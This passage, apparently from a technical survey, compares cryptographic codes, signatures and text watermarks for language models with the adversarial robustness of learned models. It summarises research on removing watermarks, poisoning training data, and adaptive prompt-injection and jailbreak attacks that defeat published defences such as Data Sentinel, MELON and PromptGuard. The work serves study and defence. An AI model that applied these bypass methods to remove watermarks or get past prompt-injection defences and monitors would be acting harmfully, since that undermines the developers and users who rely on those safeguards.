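| 6 | 52.3% | About 11,500 | 1 × 10²¹ |
| 10 | 50.3% | About 680,000 | 3 × 10³³ |

A codeword of 10,000 bits can have fewer than 10,000 independent checks, so at this noise level even sets of six are slightly too large. Christ and Gunn let the size of the sets grow in proportion to log n, which is about as fast as a constant fraction of errors allows. An attacker can then find a check in roughly n^(log n) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. In practice the sets may be much smaller. In *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) note that the most robust version of one image watermark uses sets of three, so an attacker can recover its key in about n³ steps.

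### Editors who study the watermark

The first proofs covered only editors whose changes don't depend on the key or on earlier outputs. A real editor can collect many watermarked texts and may be able to run the detector. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) recounts an example where this matters, in which a model watermarks its answers unless the prompt contains the watermark. An editor who can't see watermarked text would never trigger this exception, but anyone else can ask a question, paste the answer back in as the next prompt, and get text without a watermark.

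Alrabiah and colleagues call a code adaptively robust if it withstands an editor who can study codewords before choosing the errors. They prove that a slightly modified version of Christ and Gunn's code has this property even if the editor holds the encoding key and chooses the encoder's randomness. The detector still recognizes a codeword with errors in any fraction of its bits below 1/2. If the codeword must carry one bit of information, the limit drops to the usual 1/4 for binary codes.

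The robustness proof doesn't assume that any problem is hard. As far as the editor knows, the detector's parity checks could be any random selection from the huge number consistent with the encoding key. Alrabiah and colleagues show that every error pattern below the limit leaves clearly more than half of all the possible checks with an even sum. The editor therefore can't expect any pattern to defeat a random selection, however long they spend computing it. The checks must stay secret, because an editor who learned them could remove the watermark with very few changes.

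An editor with access to the detector could gradually learn the checks from its answers. To prevent this, Alrabiah and colleagues make the detector accept exactly those strings that lie within a fixed distance of a codeword the encoder has issued. The encoder puts a random seed and an authentication tag inside the message and derives the rest of its randomness from the seed and the message. The detector can then recover the message, recompute the original codeword and measure the string's exact distance from it. Editors learn nothing from the detector's answers that they couldn't work out from the codewords they already have. This step does depend on a limit on the editor's computing power, because an editor with unlimited power could forge the tag.

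### What remains for the computing limit to do

In 2025, Christ and colleagues removed the need to keep the detection key from the editor. Their watermark survives a limited number of edits even if the editor knows the key and has unlimited computing power. The encoder starts with a Reed–Solomon codeword, shuffles its positions, relabels the symbols separately at each position, and replaces a constant fraction of the symbols with random ones. The detector reverses the shuffle and the relabelling, then runs an ordinary decoder, which corrects worst-case errors.

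This scheme resembles Lipton's scrambling but reuses the same key for every codeword. In Lipton's scheme, reuse would let the channel add two transmissions and cancel the mask. The new scheme includes random symbols to prevent attacks of that kind. Christ and colleagues show that leaving out the shuffle, the relabelling or the random symbols makes the scheme insecure for some codes. Their permuted codes conjecture is that all three together make the codewords look random. Only this property, which keeps the watermark undetectable, requires a limit on anyone's computation.

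The watermark tolerates few edits. For text with *a* bits of randomness per token, the fraction of edits it is guaranteed to tolerate is proportional to about *a*⁷, so halving the randomness reduces that fraction by a factor of about 128. The encoding key also has to stay secret. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) develops codes with a public encoding key that use constant-size symbols and tolerate insertions and deletions.

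Pseudorandom codes rest on less secure assumptions than signatures, which exist if any one-way function does. *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (2025) proves that standard cryptographic tools, used as black boxes, can't produce a pseudorandom code that tolerates a constant fraction of random errors. Designers therefore need more specific assumptions.

Christ and Gunn rely on learning parity with noise, a version of the LWE problem modulo 2. They assume either that solving it takes about 2^(√n) steps, or that solving it is merely infeasible but detecting a planted parity check is infeasible too. After a reviewer pointed out that a published theorem refuted the second assumption for their chosen parameters, they changed the parameters, and their results still held. *Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking* (2026) reports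 that Wang and colleagues have since found attacks on the parity-check construction that recover part of the key or remove the watermark.

Signatures are useful for watermarks too, because someone may want to frame a developer by putting its watermark on harmful text. An ordinary signature would prevent this but would become invalid after a single edit. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, use signatures that remain valid for text close to the signed text and that nobody can feasibly forge for text far from it. The detector may still miss some text close to the model's output or flag some text far from it, but no attacker can feasibly find an example of either error.

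Signed inputs and watermarked outputs both give the defender a code designer's advantage, because someone encodes the data before the attacker sees it. The two methods use the limit on the attacker's computing power for different purposes.

| | Signed inputs | Watermarked output |
|---|---|---|
| Who encodes the data | The source of the inputs | The developer of the model |
| What the receiver learns | The correct label, or that someone tampered | Whether the model produced the text |
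| What must be infeasible | Forging a signature | Distinguishing codewords from random strings |
| What defeats it if changes are unlimited | A new key and a new signature | A complete rewrite |

The last row matters more for text than for signed images, because a complete rewrite can be as useful to the editor as the original. Someone with a model of similar quality can write a fresh answer. Christ and colleagues conclude that no watermark can withstand every removal strategy. Their guarantee, like those for codes, covers only an attacker who makes a limited number of changes.

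## Why attacks on learned models are often cheap to find

Without signed inputs like those of Garg and colleagues, a defender has to hope that harmful changes are hard to find for some other reason. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) proved that such changes are not hard to find in a broad class of tasks where each input's coordinates are independent, like separate coin flips. If a classifier already gets a constant fraction of these inputs wrong, a polynomial-time attacker can make it fail on almost all of them by changing on the order of √n of the n coordinates. Ignoring constant factors, that is 100 out of 10,000.

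### Errors lie close to almost every input

The proof relies on concentration of measure. Suppose an input consists of 10,000 fair coin flips, and a classifier is wrong whenever more than 5,116 of them are heads. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 50, so the classifier is wrong on about 1% of inputs. A typical input has about 5,000 heads, and turning 117 tails into heads makes the classifier wrong. For 99% of inputs, 233 changes or fewer are enough.

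Real error regions have more complicated shapes and may be scattered in many pieces, but this doesn't help the defender. If an input's n coordinates are independent and the classifier is wrong with probability ε, then all but a fraction δ of inputs can be turned into errors by changing at most a constant times √(n ln(1/(εδ))) coordinates.

This guarantees only that a harmful input exists nearby. In the coin example, an attacker who doesn't know the rule and flips 117 random positions of a typical input succeeds only if all 117 were tails, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 10³⁵. If every search went like this, limiting the attacker's computation would protect the classifier. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) proved in *Computational Concentration of Measure* that guessing among nearby inputs fails in general, as does any set of queries fixed in advance. An efficient attack has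 to choose its queries based on earlier answers and try inputs far from the original.

### From existence to an algorithm

Their attack goes through the coordinates in order and settles each one before moving to the next. Let q be the probability that the classifier is wrong if the settled coordinates stay as they are and the rest are random. The attacker estimates q by filling in the rest at random many times and counting the errors. For each coordinate, the attacker then does one of three things, where λ is a small number fixed in advance:

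- If some value would multiply q by at least e^λ, the attacker uses the value that raises q most.
- If no value would do that, but the original value would divide q by at least e^λ, the attacker replaces it with the value that is best for q.
- Otherwise the attacker keeps the original value.

At the start, q is the classifier's error rate ε. Once the last coordinate is fixed, nothing is random, so q is either 0 or 1. If the attack uses exact values of q, it always ends with q = 1, because it replaces any value that would make q fall sharply.

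A short calculation bounds the number of changes. Over the whole attack, ln q rises from ln ε to 0, a total of ln(1/ε). Each change contributes at least λ. The coordinates that the attacker leaves alone push q up and down at random, and this lowers ln q by at most λ²/2 per coordinate on average. The expected number of changes T therefore satisfies

λT − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε),

and the best choice of λ gives T ≤ √(2n ln(1/ε)). With an error rate of 1% and 10,000 coordinates, this is about 303 changes, or 3% of the input. A practical version has to work with estimates of q, which costs only a constant factor.

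The 2018 attack is similar but looks for additive increases in q, so it needs many more changes when errors are rare. It is guaranteed to raise the error rate from μ to ρ with at most (2/μ)√(n ln(2/(1 − ρ))) changes on average. Going from 10% to 99% could take 4,600 changes when the input has 10,000 coordinates, which is nearly half of them. With a million coordinates, the share falls to 4.6%. The 2019 version also works when the initial error rate is as low as one over any polynomial in n, which is too low for the 2018 guarantee to be useful.

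An attack that runs in polynomial time can still be impractical. The bound on the 2018 attack's running time grows as n¹², which is 10⁴⁸ steps at n = 10,000, though a real attacker may need fewer. The theorem rules out any guarantee against all polynomial-time attackers for these tasks, but with a bound this large, guarantees may still be possible against attackers limited to a fixed amount of computation.

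### Images may escape, but training data does not

The attack relies on the coin flips being independent. When the attacker changes one flip, the remaining flips are still a fair sample of what could follow, so the estimates of q remain valid. Pixels in a photograph depend on their neighbours, so after one pixel changes, the rest of the photograph is no longer typical of pictures that contain the new value. For this reason, Etesami and colleagues say their attacks don't rule out robust classifiers for images or speech. Signed inputs are an extreme case of dependence, because changing one bit of the image requires an entirely different signature.

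The results also depend on how changes to the input are measured. The theorems use the number of changed coordinates, regardless of how large each change is. Etesami and colleagues extended theirs to Gaussian inputs with a limit on the sum of the absolute changes. For Gaussian inputs and ordinary Euclidean distance, harmful inputs are also nearby, but Mahloujifar and Mahmoody left open whether an efficient attacker can find them. The theorems also don't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, because in them an attack succeeds only if the classifier's answer is wrong for the altered input.

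Training data is more exposed than a single photograph, because learning theory usually assumes that the photographs in a training set are independent draws from the same source, while the pixels within a photograph depend on one another. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody could therefore apply the same attack to the training set, treating each example as a coordinate. Suppose a learning algorithm has a 1% chance of producing a model that mislabels one particular input. By the formula above, an attacker who can replace about 3,000 of a million training examples can make that failure almost certain. The replacements all have correct labels, so checking the labels won't expose them. The attacker can also choose them as the data arrives, without knowing what comes later.

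This result holds for any kind of input and any deterministic learner that runs in polynomial time. It is consistent with the existence of algorithms that provably learn from partly corrupted data, because those algorithms limit a model's overall error, while this attacker wants to cause one specific failure. The attack may still be too expensive to use on large models. To estimate q, the attacker has to retrain the model many times on randomly completed data sets, which is easy for a small classifier but unaffordable for a model that costs millions of dollars to train.

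### Limited computation can also stop the defender

A defender has to find a robust classifier before using it, and that search may be computationally infeasible. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, proposed this as a possible reason why known classifiers are so easy to fool. They constructed a task in which a modest number of examples provides enough information to identify a robust classifier, but computing it appears to take exponential time.

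In this task, one coordinate is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A learner quickly finds a simple rule based on that coordinate, and an attacker defeats the rule by changing the coordinate by ρ. The other coordinates also reveal the label, and much more robustly, but only along a few hidden directions. In all other directions the data is Gaussian noise. Even along the hidden directions, the two classes match that noise in their averages, variances and many other statistics.

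A learner with unlimited time could test every candidate set of directions against the examples. Bubeck and colleagues proved that a learner needs exponentially many queries if each query returns only an approximate average over the data. Most standard training methods, including gradient descent, work from such averages. Some methods don't, and the task is only conjectured to be hard for them.

A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), used cryptography to cover every feasible learner. In its construction, inputs of one class are a 0 followed by the output of a pseudorandom generator, and inputs of the other class are a 1 followed by truly random bits. A classifier can tell the classes apart by reading the first bit, until an attacker sets that bit to 0. The classifier then has to distinguish the generator's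 output from random bits, which is infeasible without a secret, called a trapdoor, that examples alone don't reveal.

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, noticed a weakness in this example. Even a classifier that has the trapdoor must try every combination of changed bits, so it is efficient only if the attacker changes a few. Their own tasks add an error-correcting code, which preserves enough information for an efficient classifier to tolerate changes to an eighth of the bits. But if one-way functions exist, no feasible learner can find a classifier that does noticeably better than guessing under attack, because the cryptography hides how to use that information.

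They also constructed tasks for which every robust classifier takes too long to run, even if someone supplies it ready-made. Together with earlier work, this gives five possible explanations for a model's lack of robustness:

| Obstacle | What theorists have shown |
|---|---|
| No robust classifier exists | True of some constructed tasks |
| A robust classifier exists but is too slow to run | True of some constructed tasks |
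| A fast one exists, but learning it takes more examples | True of some tasks, but the extra factor is at most proportional to the dimension |
| The examples suffice, but training takes too long | True of some constructed tasks, mostly under cryptographic assumptions |
| Nobody has found the right algorithm yet | Not ruled out for natural tasks |

People recognize objects quickly and are hard to fool, which suggests that fast robust classifiers exist for natural images. Degwekar and colleagues give a reason to think that learning them is feasible too. They prove that if a task has an efficient robust classifier but learning one is infeasible, then the task yields a one-way function. They would be surprised if ordinary image classification produced cryptography, so they suggest that the right learning algorithm for natural tasks may not have been discovered yet. However, their theorem counts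 a task as infeasible to learn only if a single efficient attacker defeats every classifier that a feasible learner could produce. Natural tasks could be hard in a weaker sense that the theorem doesn't cover.

The same intuition suggests that adversarial examples are not hard to find. Garg and colleagues proved that a classifier can be safer against attackers with limited computation than against unlimited ones only if the task generates problems that are hard on average. If natural images don't pose such problems for the learner, they probably don't pose them for the attacker either.

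### What a trained model lacks

The text that chatbots and web-browsing agents read has no hash or signature to reveal tampering. Codes also need a limit on how much the attacker can change. Researchers who study attacks on images set a similar limit so that the picture still looks the same to a person. For small pictures, each pixel can typically change by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. Prompts have no natural limit of this kind. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around a model's safeguards and may write the entire prompt. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document, email or web page that an AI agent will read. The attacker can't change the user's request but can fill the document with any text, so in coding terms the error fraction in the document is 100%.

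Since the user's request arrives intact, the developer could in principle tell the model which text to trust. A defence called Spotlighting does this with special markers. But unlike a signature check, which is a short program that rejects every invalid signature, a model has only learned to give marked text more weight, so sufficiently persuasive text elsewhere in the prompt can outweigh the marker.

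Trained models are also fixed between updates, so an attack that works today will work for anyone who copies it until the model changes. Similarly, any code that doesn't use randomness can be defeated by a stored error pattern. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured how much reusing attacks helps. In its tests, a group of AI agents attacked a model in 100 scenarios, with up to 150 attempts at each. When the strongest attacker started each scenario from scratch, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted every attempt in 35% of scenarios. When the attacker could save what had worked in one scenario and reuse it in the next, that fell to 5%.

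A company that hosts its own model can retrain it when attacks become known. Kurakin and colleagues report that the best attacks from a large public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But a developer that releases a model's weights for download can't update the copies that others hold. Retraining also differs from drawing a new random seed, because old attacks may still help. Strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model helped a weaker attacker against Gemini 3.8 Flash, reducing the share of scenarios the model resisted from 91% to 73%.

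### Defences that keep a secret

Some defences rely on a secret or on randomness, as codes do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested two such defences against prompt injection.

Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and instructs it to repeat the key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the detector fails to repeat the key, the text has probably hijacked it, and the defence flags the text. The developers had reported that Data Sentinel caught almost all attacks. Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case they tried, and the target model then performed the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. Keeping the key secret did not help, because the attacker does not have to produce a string that depends on it, as someone forging a signature would. The attacker only needs text that leaves the detector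 able to repeat whatever key it has.

MELON runs an agent twice, once with the user's request and once with an unrelated task that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. If the agent takes the same actions both times, the instructions for those actions must have come from the document. An automated attack that used no knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one that used full knowledge of its design succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping the design secret therefore lowered the success rate by only 19 percentage points, whereas a signature scheme remains secure when everything except the key is public.

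Secrecy has a modest effect for images as well. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks on 181 image classifiers. The attacker couldn't query the target and had to prepare each attack on a substitute model. Attacks did more damage when both the substitute and the target had some defence against adversarial examples, or when neither did.

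The benefit to the defender varied widely. Against undefended models for small images, choosing a defended substitute reduced the attacker's damage by at least 49 percentage points on average. Against defended models, choosing an undefended substitute reduced it by only about 5 points, and by less than 2 for larger images. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that developers can gain by hiding whether they use a defence, and by mixing several defences. But an attacker can try both possibilities for whether a defence is used, whereas a 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

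Randomness can give a guarantee without any secret. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote among the model's answers. For small enough changes, this provably protects against attackers with unlimited computing power, so the guarantee doesn't rely on a computing limit. Fenaux and colleagues think such provable defences often take too much computation to run. These defences also cover only small changes, so they offer little protection against an attacker who can write a whole document.

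### Attackers who adapt to the defence

No proof covers the defences that developers use, so the evidence for them comes from tests. Many of those tests reuse a fixed list of old attacks, which is like testing a code only against random noise. An adaptive attacker instead studies the defence, watches how it responds and revises the attack.

Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in this way. They used automated searches, attacker models trained by trial and error, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

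| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Special wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90%, except 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

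The benchmarks differed between defences, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences. On a subset of scenarios that both the automated search and the human participants attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants together succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power. They accept that a defence may rely on computational difficulty, but they distinguish breaking cryptography from running a cluster of graphics processors for a day. A thousand processors that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second can perform about 2⁷⁶ operations in a day. At that rate, forging a signature that takes 2¹²⁸ steps to forge would take about 10¹³ years.

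Attacks often succeed with much smaller budgets. Kurakin and colleagues limited their attackers to 320 attempts per scenario. The attacker could write text into one of the target agent's tool results, and had to make the agent call a second, unrelated tool with the right settings. The table gives the share of the 100 scenarios in which the target resisted their strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon.

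| Target model | Resisted after 150 attempts | Resisted after 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

These figures probably overstate the danger to a real user. The researchers switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models, and most of the unwanted actions were harmless, so they looked less like attacks. The newest model is far more robust than its predecessors, and when older Gemini models attacked it, none succeeded in any scenario within 150 attempts. But roughly doubling the attempts raised the strongest attacker's success rate against it from 13% to 34%. By contrast, doubling an attacker's effort against a secure signature might raise the chance of a forgery from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to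 2⁻⁹⁹.

Other evaluations from 2026 found the same weakness to varying degrees. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks compromised two kinds of web-browsing agent about 92% of the time, averaged over ten or eleven defences. Many of those defences already failed against ordinary attacks. With SnapGuard, which had seemed to work, the compromise rate for one of the agents rose from 16% under ordinary attacks to 81% under adaptive ones.

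The gap was smaller in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), where adapting the attacks raised their average success rate against defences on a small model from 22% to 42%. Some of that increase may come from how the cases were chosen, because the adaptive tests used 40 cases selected as vulnerable, while the ordinary tests used 420.

An attacker's persistence also matters. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker spent up to 500 rounds trying to make each system disclose protected information. Every defence that relied on a model's own judgement eventually failed. The strongest of these lasted 247 to 277 rounds, so they would have appeared secure in a 200-round test.

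One defence in that evaluation, a filter on the system's output, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for Progent, which controls an agent's actions from outside the model. Ordinary attacks succeeded against it 4.2% of the time and an adaptive attack only 2.6%. The adaptive attack was a single hand-made one, so a more determined attacker might do better. Like a signature check, both defences apply a rule outside the model, so an attacker who persuades the model still has to get past the rule.

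## How much more computation one side needs than the other

Cryptography protects a defender with very little computation. Making and checking a digital signature takes well under a billion operations, while forging one may take about 3 × 10³⁸. For learned models, theorists have proved a much weaker general guarantee, in which the winning side may need the square of the number of operations its opponent uses.

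The guarantee comes from Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025, revised October 2026). They measure each side's computing budget by the number of logic gates in its circuit, which is roughly the number of steps its computation takes.

### Attacks that beat every defender

An input that fools one model often fools others too, even if their developers trained them separately. Gluch and colleagues ask when the existence of an attack on each individual model implies a single attack that works on all of them. Their attacker may submit any input at all, not just a slightly altered natural one, which suits prompts and web pages better than the usual assumptions about images do. In return, the defender may flag inputs as suspicious in addition to answering them. They define three things:

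- **Transferable attack.** The attacker produces inputs without seeing any particular model. Every defender within a given budget gets many of them wrong, and flags them about as often as natural inputs.
- **Adversarial defence.** The defender publishes a trained model and a rule for flagging inputs, and keeps only the rule's random choices secret. The model makes few errors on natural inputs. Against every attacker within a given budget, either the model still answers mostly correctly, or the rule flags the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural ones.
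- **Active adversarial defence.** The defender publishes a model and a rule as before, but computes the actual answers with a further procedure that runs after the attacker's input arrives.

A transferable attack must fool defenders without raising suspicion, and either requirement is easy to meet alone. Bizarre inputs may fool every defender, but they are easy to flag. Natural inputs avoid that problem but don't fool any defender.

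Public-key encryption can meet both. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. In one of Gluch and colleagues' tasks, each natural input contains a public key, a visible bit, and an encryption of the same bit. The right answer is the encrypted bit, so a model can answer perfectly by reading the unencrypted one. The attacker encrypts a random bit and writes another, chosen independently, next to it, so the visible bit is wrong half the time. A defender who can't break the encryption can only guess the answer and can't tell whether the two bits agree.

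This attack takes almost no computation and defeats every polynomial-time defender. The hard problem helps the attacker here, whereas in coding it helps the receiver. Gluch and colleagues can extend any classification task in the same way, by attaching an encrypted 0 to every natural input and letting an encrypted 1 reverse the correct answer.

For other tasks, the defence needs little computation. Suppose the right answer is 1 for numbers at or above an unknown threshold and 0 for numbers below it. After a thousand random examples, the defender knows that the threshold lies between the largest example labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. The defender flags every input in that gap, which contains only about 0.2% of natural inputs. An attacker can cause an error only by submitting a number from the gap, so the defender flags every successful attack, however much computation the attacker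 uses.

### Every classification task has one or the other

Gluch and colleagues prove that a classification task always has an attack or a defence of this kind, provided that a small enough circuit can learn the task. For any budget S, at least one of the following exists:

- a transferable attack of size about S that beats all defenders well below √S, or
- an adversarial defence of size about S that withstands all attackers well below √S.

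This isn't obvious from the definitions. If there is no transferable attack, then each attacker fails against some defender, but it could be a different defender each time. An adversarial defence has to withstand all the attackers at once. The proof closes this gap by treating the contest as a game:

1. List every attacker and every defender of some small size s. Score each pairing by the probability that the defender answers correctly, plus the difference between its flag rates on the attacker's inputs and on natural ones. The defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one.
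2. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, each side has a best way of choosing among its circuits at random. The resulting average score is the value of the game.
3. The best mixture could involve an astronomical number of circuits. Richard Lipton and Neal Young proved in 1994, the year of Lipton's paper on bounded channels, that a small sample from the mixture does nearly as well. There are only about e^(s log s) possible opponents, so a sample of about s log s circuits is enough to do well against all of them.
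4. If the value is low, the attacker's sample is a transferable attack. If it is high, the defender's sample can be turned into an adversarial defence.

The square in the theorem comes from the third step. Combining a sample of s log s circuits, each of size s, gives a circuit of size about s², ignoring logarithms. A winner of size S is therefore guaranteed to beat only opponents of size about √S.

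In the last step, the defender publishes an ordinary trained model f, secretly picks one circuit B from the sample, and secretly tosses a coin. On heads, the defender flags an input whenever B does, and on tails, whenever B and f give different answers. If an attacker finds inputs that f gets wrong, B tends either to flag them or to answer them correctly and so disagree with f. Seeing f doesn't help the attacker, who could have trained a similar model within the same budget. As with a code's secret key, the protection depends on the attacker not knowing B or the coin toss.

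An earlier theorem by Gluch and other co-authors had a third possibility, a watermark. Unlike the text watermarks described above, this one is in the model itself and lets whoever trained the model prove ownership if someone copies it. The new theorem removes this possibility and gives stronger guarantees. For example, when attacks make defenders err on at least 10% of inputs, the new argument guarantees that a defender's flag rates on attacks and natural inputs differ by less than 1 percentage point, whereas the earlier one could guarantee only a difference of less than 80 points.

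The corresponding defence is much weaker than a cryptographic one. Either the published model errs on fewer than 25% of the attacker's inputs, or the rates at which the rule flags natural inputs and the attacker's inputs differ by at least 0.005 percentage points. A defender might need tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of inputs to notice such a difference, depending on how often the rule flags natural inputs.

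Gluch and colleagues call their result good news either way, because developers can either use the defence or stop looking for one at that budget. But the proof doesn't show which of the two exists for a given task or give a practical way to construct it, since the game includes every possible circuit of size s.

### What the square root is worth

Suppose a developer spends 10²⁴ operations on a defence, which is in the range of a large training run. The square root of that number is 10¹², and a processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second completes 10¹² operations in a millisecond.

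| Defender's budget | Largest attacker covered | Attacker's time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 10¹² | 0.001 seconds |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 1 second |
| 10⁴⁶ | 10²³ | About 3 years |

These figures are generous to the defender. The theorem's exact limit on the attacker is 3√S/(4 log S), which reduces 10¹² to about 10¹⁰.

With a thousand processors, an attacker could do the three years of work in the last row in little more than a day, but a defender would need about 3 × 10²⁰ years to perform 10⁴⁶ operations. Guruswami and Smith's codes have a similar drawback, since they also have to use more computation than the channel.

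The theorem covers the worst case, so a particular task may allow a far better defence, as the threshold example does. Nobody knows whether classification requires a quadratic gap or a better proof could narrow it. The theorem also assumes that the attacker submits inputs once and gets no feedback, whereas the automated attackers that Kurakin and colleagues tested could learn from each failure.

### When an input has many right answers

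The proof relies on each input having only one right answer, so that a disagreement between B and f shows that one of them is wrong. This reasoning fails for generative tasks, which have many valid answers. For example, two chatbots can write different but equally good replies to the same question. Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the gap between the budgets is slightly less than quadratic.

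The construction starts with a long computation that parallel computing can't speed up much. An input contains the state of the computation after ℓ steps, with a short proof that the state is correct. A valid answer is any state at least √ℓ steps further on, with its own proof. Natural inputs nearly always come from the first few steps. Half of them are encrypted, so a model can't tell which step they come from.

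Suppose the developer can afford 10¹² steps of this computation during training. The published model can store some of the states along the way and return one of them as its answer. It can't return a state from far beyond step 10¹², because nobody has computed one. An attacker can exploit this without doing the whole computation:

1. The attacker takes a natural input from one of the first steps and asks the model for an answer.
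2. The attacker submits the answer as the next input, and keeps going. Each answer is at least √ℓ steps further on, so about two million rounds are enough to reach step 10¹².
3. At some point the model fails to give a valid answer. The attacker encrypts the input that caused the failure and submits it as the attack.

The encrypted input looks like any other, so a flagging rule can't pick it out. An active defender can still answer it, without decrypting it, by running the computation for another √ℓ steps from the state the attacker supplied. That takes about a million steps, because the attacker can't have reached a state much beyond 10¹² either.

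This active defence withstands attackers that can use as much computation as the whole of training. It also rules out a transferable attack, because the procedure that extends the computation needs no trained model and only about √S computation. More computation therefore doesn't guarantee a successful attack here, even though every published model is vulnerable.

The result requires limiting the published model to well below √S steps of computation per answer. If it could use a million steps, the developer could publish the active procedure itself. So the advantage comes from doing more work on the input that arrives, with a procedure that would take the attacker too much computation to run millions of times in search of a failure.

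Active defences have no comparable advantage in classification, because a defender can include the active procedure in the flagging rule and flag any input for which the procedure gives a different answer from the published model.

Gluch and colleagues need three strong cryptographic assumptions for the generative task. The first is that some computations can't be sped up much by parallel work. The second is incrementally verifiable computation, which attaches a short proof to each state and updates it at every step. The third is identity-based fully homomorphic encryption. The homomorphic part lets the defender compute on encrypted data, and the identity-based part gives the attacker keys for some encrypted inputs so that it can check the model's answers to them.

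In a second task, resources are counted in random examples instead of computing steps. A developer who trains on K examples can't publish a model that is safe from attackers with only slightly more than √K examples. But an active defender who collects about 4√K new examples after the attack arrives can answer correctly. This version uses digital signatures and short proofs that someone knows many signatures.

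Gluch and colleagues present their theorem as formal evidence that computation at inference time can improve robustness, as experiments with language models had suggested. The connection is loose, because their active defence does not use the published model and instead runs a separate procedure that is guaranteed to be correct. A language model that reasons for longer is still the same model, and an attacker's input can still lead it to a wrong answer. Whether any task forces the defender to reuse the trained model is an open question.

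### Giving a model longer to think

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a developer can let it write more of them. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether writing more steps helps OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks. They didn't train the models on the attacks or warn them about specific ones.

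In the simplest tests, the prompt contained an arithmetic problem and a marked block of text that the model had to ignore. The attacker wrote this text and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply it by seven. One attack filled the block with many examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted. Another used a second language model that learned from its failures over up to 25 attempts. Longer attacks worked better, but for a fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened when the attacker hid instructions in a web page the model was reading.

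Forty human attackers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing which of five reasoning levels the model was using. They then tried the prompts that had worked at one level on the other levels.

| | Level 1 (shortest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

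The highest level roughly doubled the human effort per success, from 11 attempts to 23. The improvement is real, but the extra attempts are a small obstacle for an attacker who can automate the search.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers controlled the length of the reasoning directly, with limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached its limit, they cut it off and asked for a final answer, and if it stopped too early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

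With 100 tokens of reasoning, the model QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the instructions hidden in its data, and with 16,000 it ignored about 75%. Over the same range, the rate at which it kept a secret contained in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. So 160 times as much reasoning reduced the failure rate against hidden instructions by a factor of about 2.6, from 65% to 25%, and halved the failure rate for secrets. The attacks were fixed, and an attacker who adapted to the longer reasoning might do better.

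### Where longer reasoning did not help

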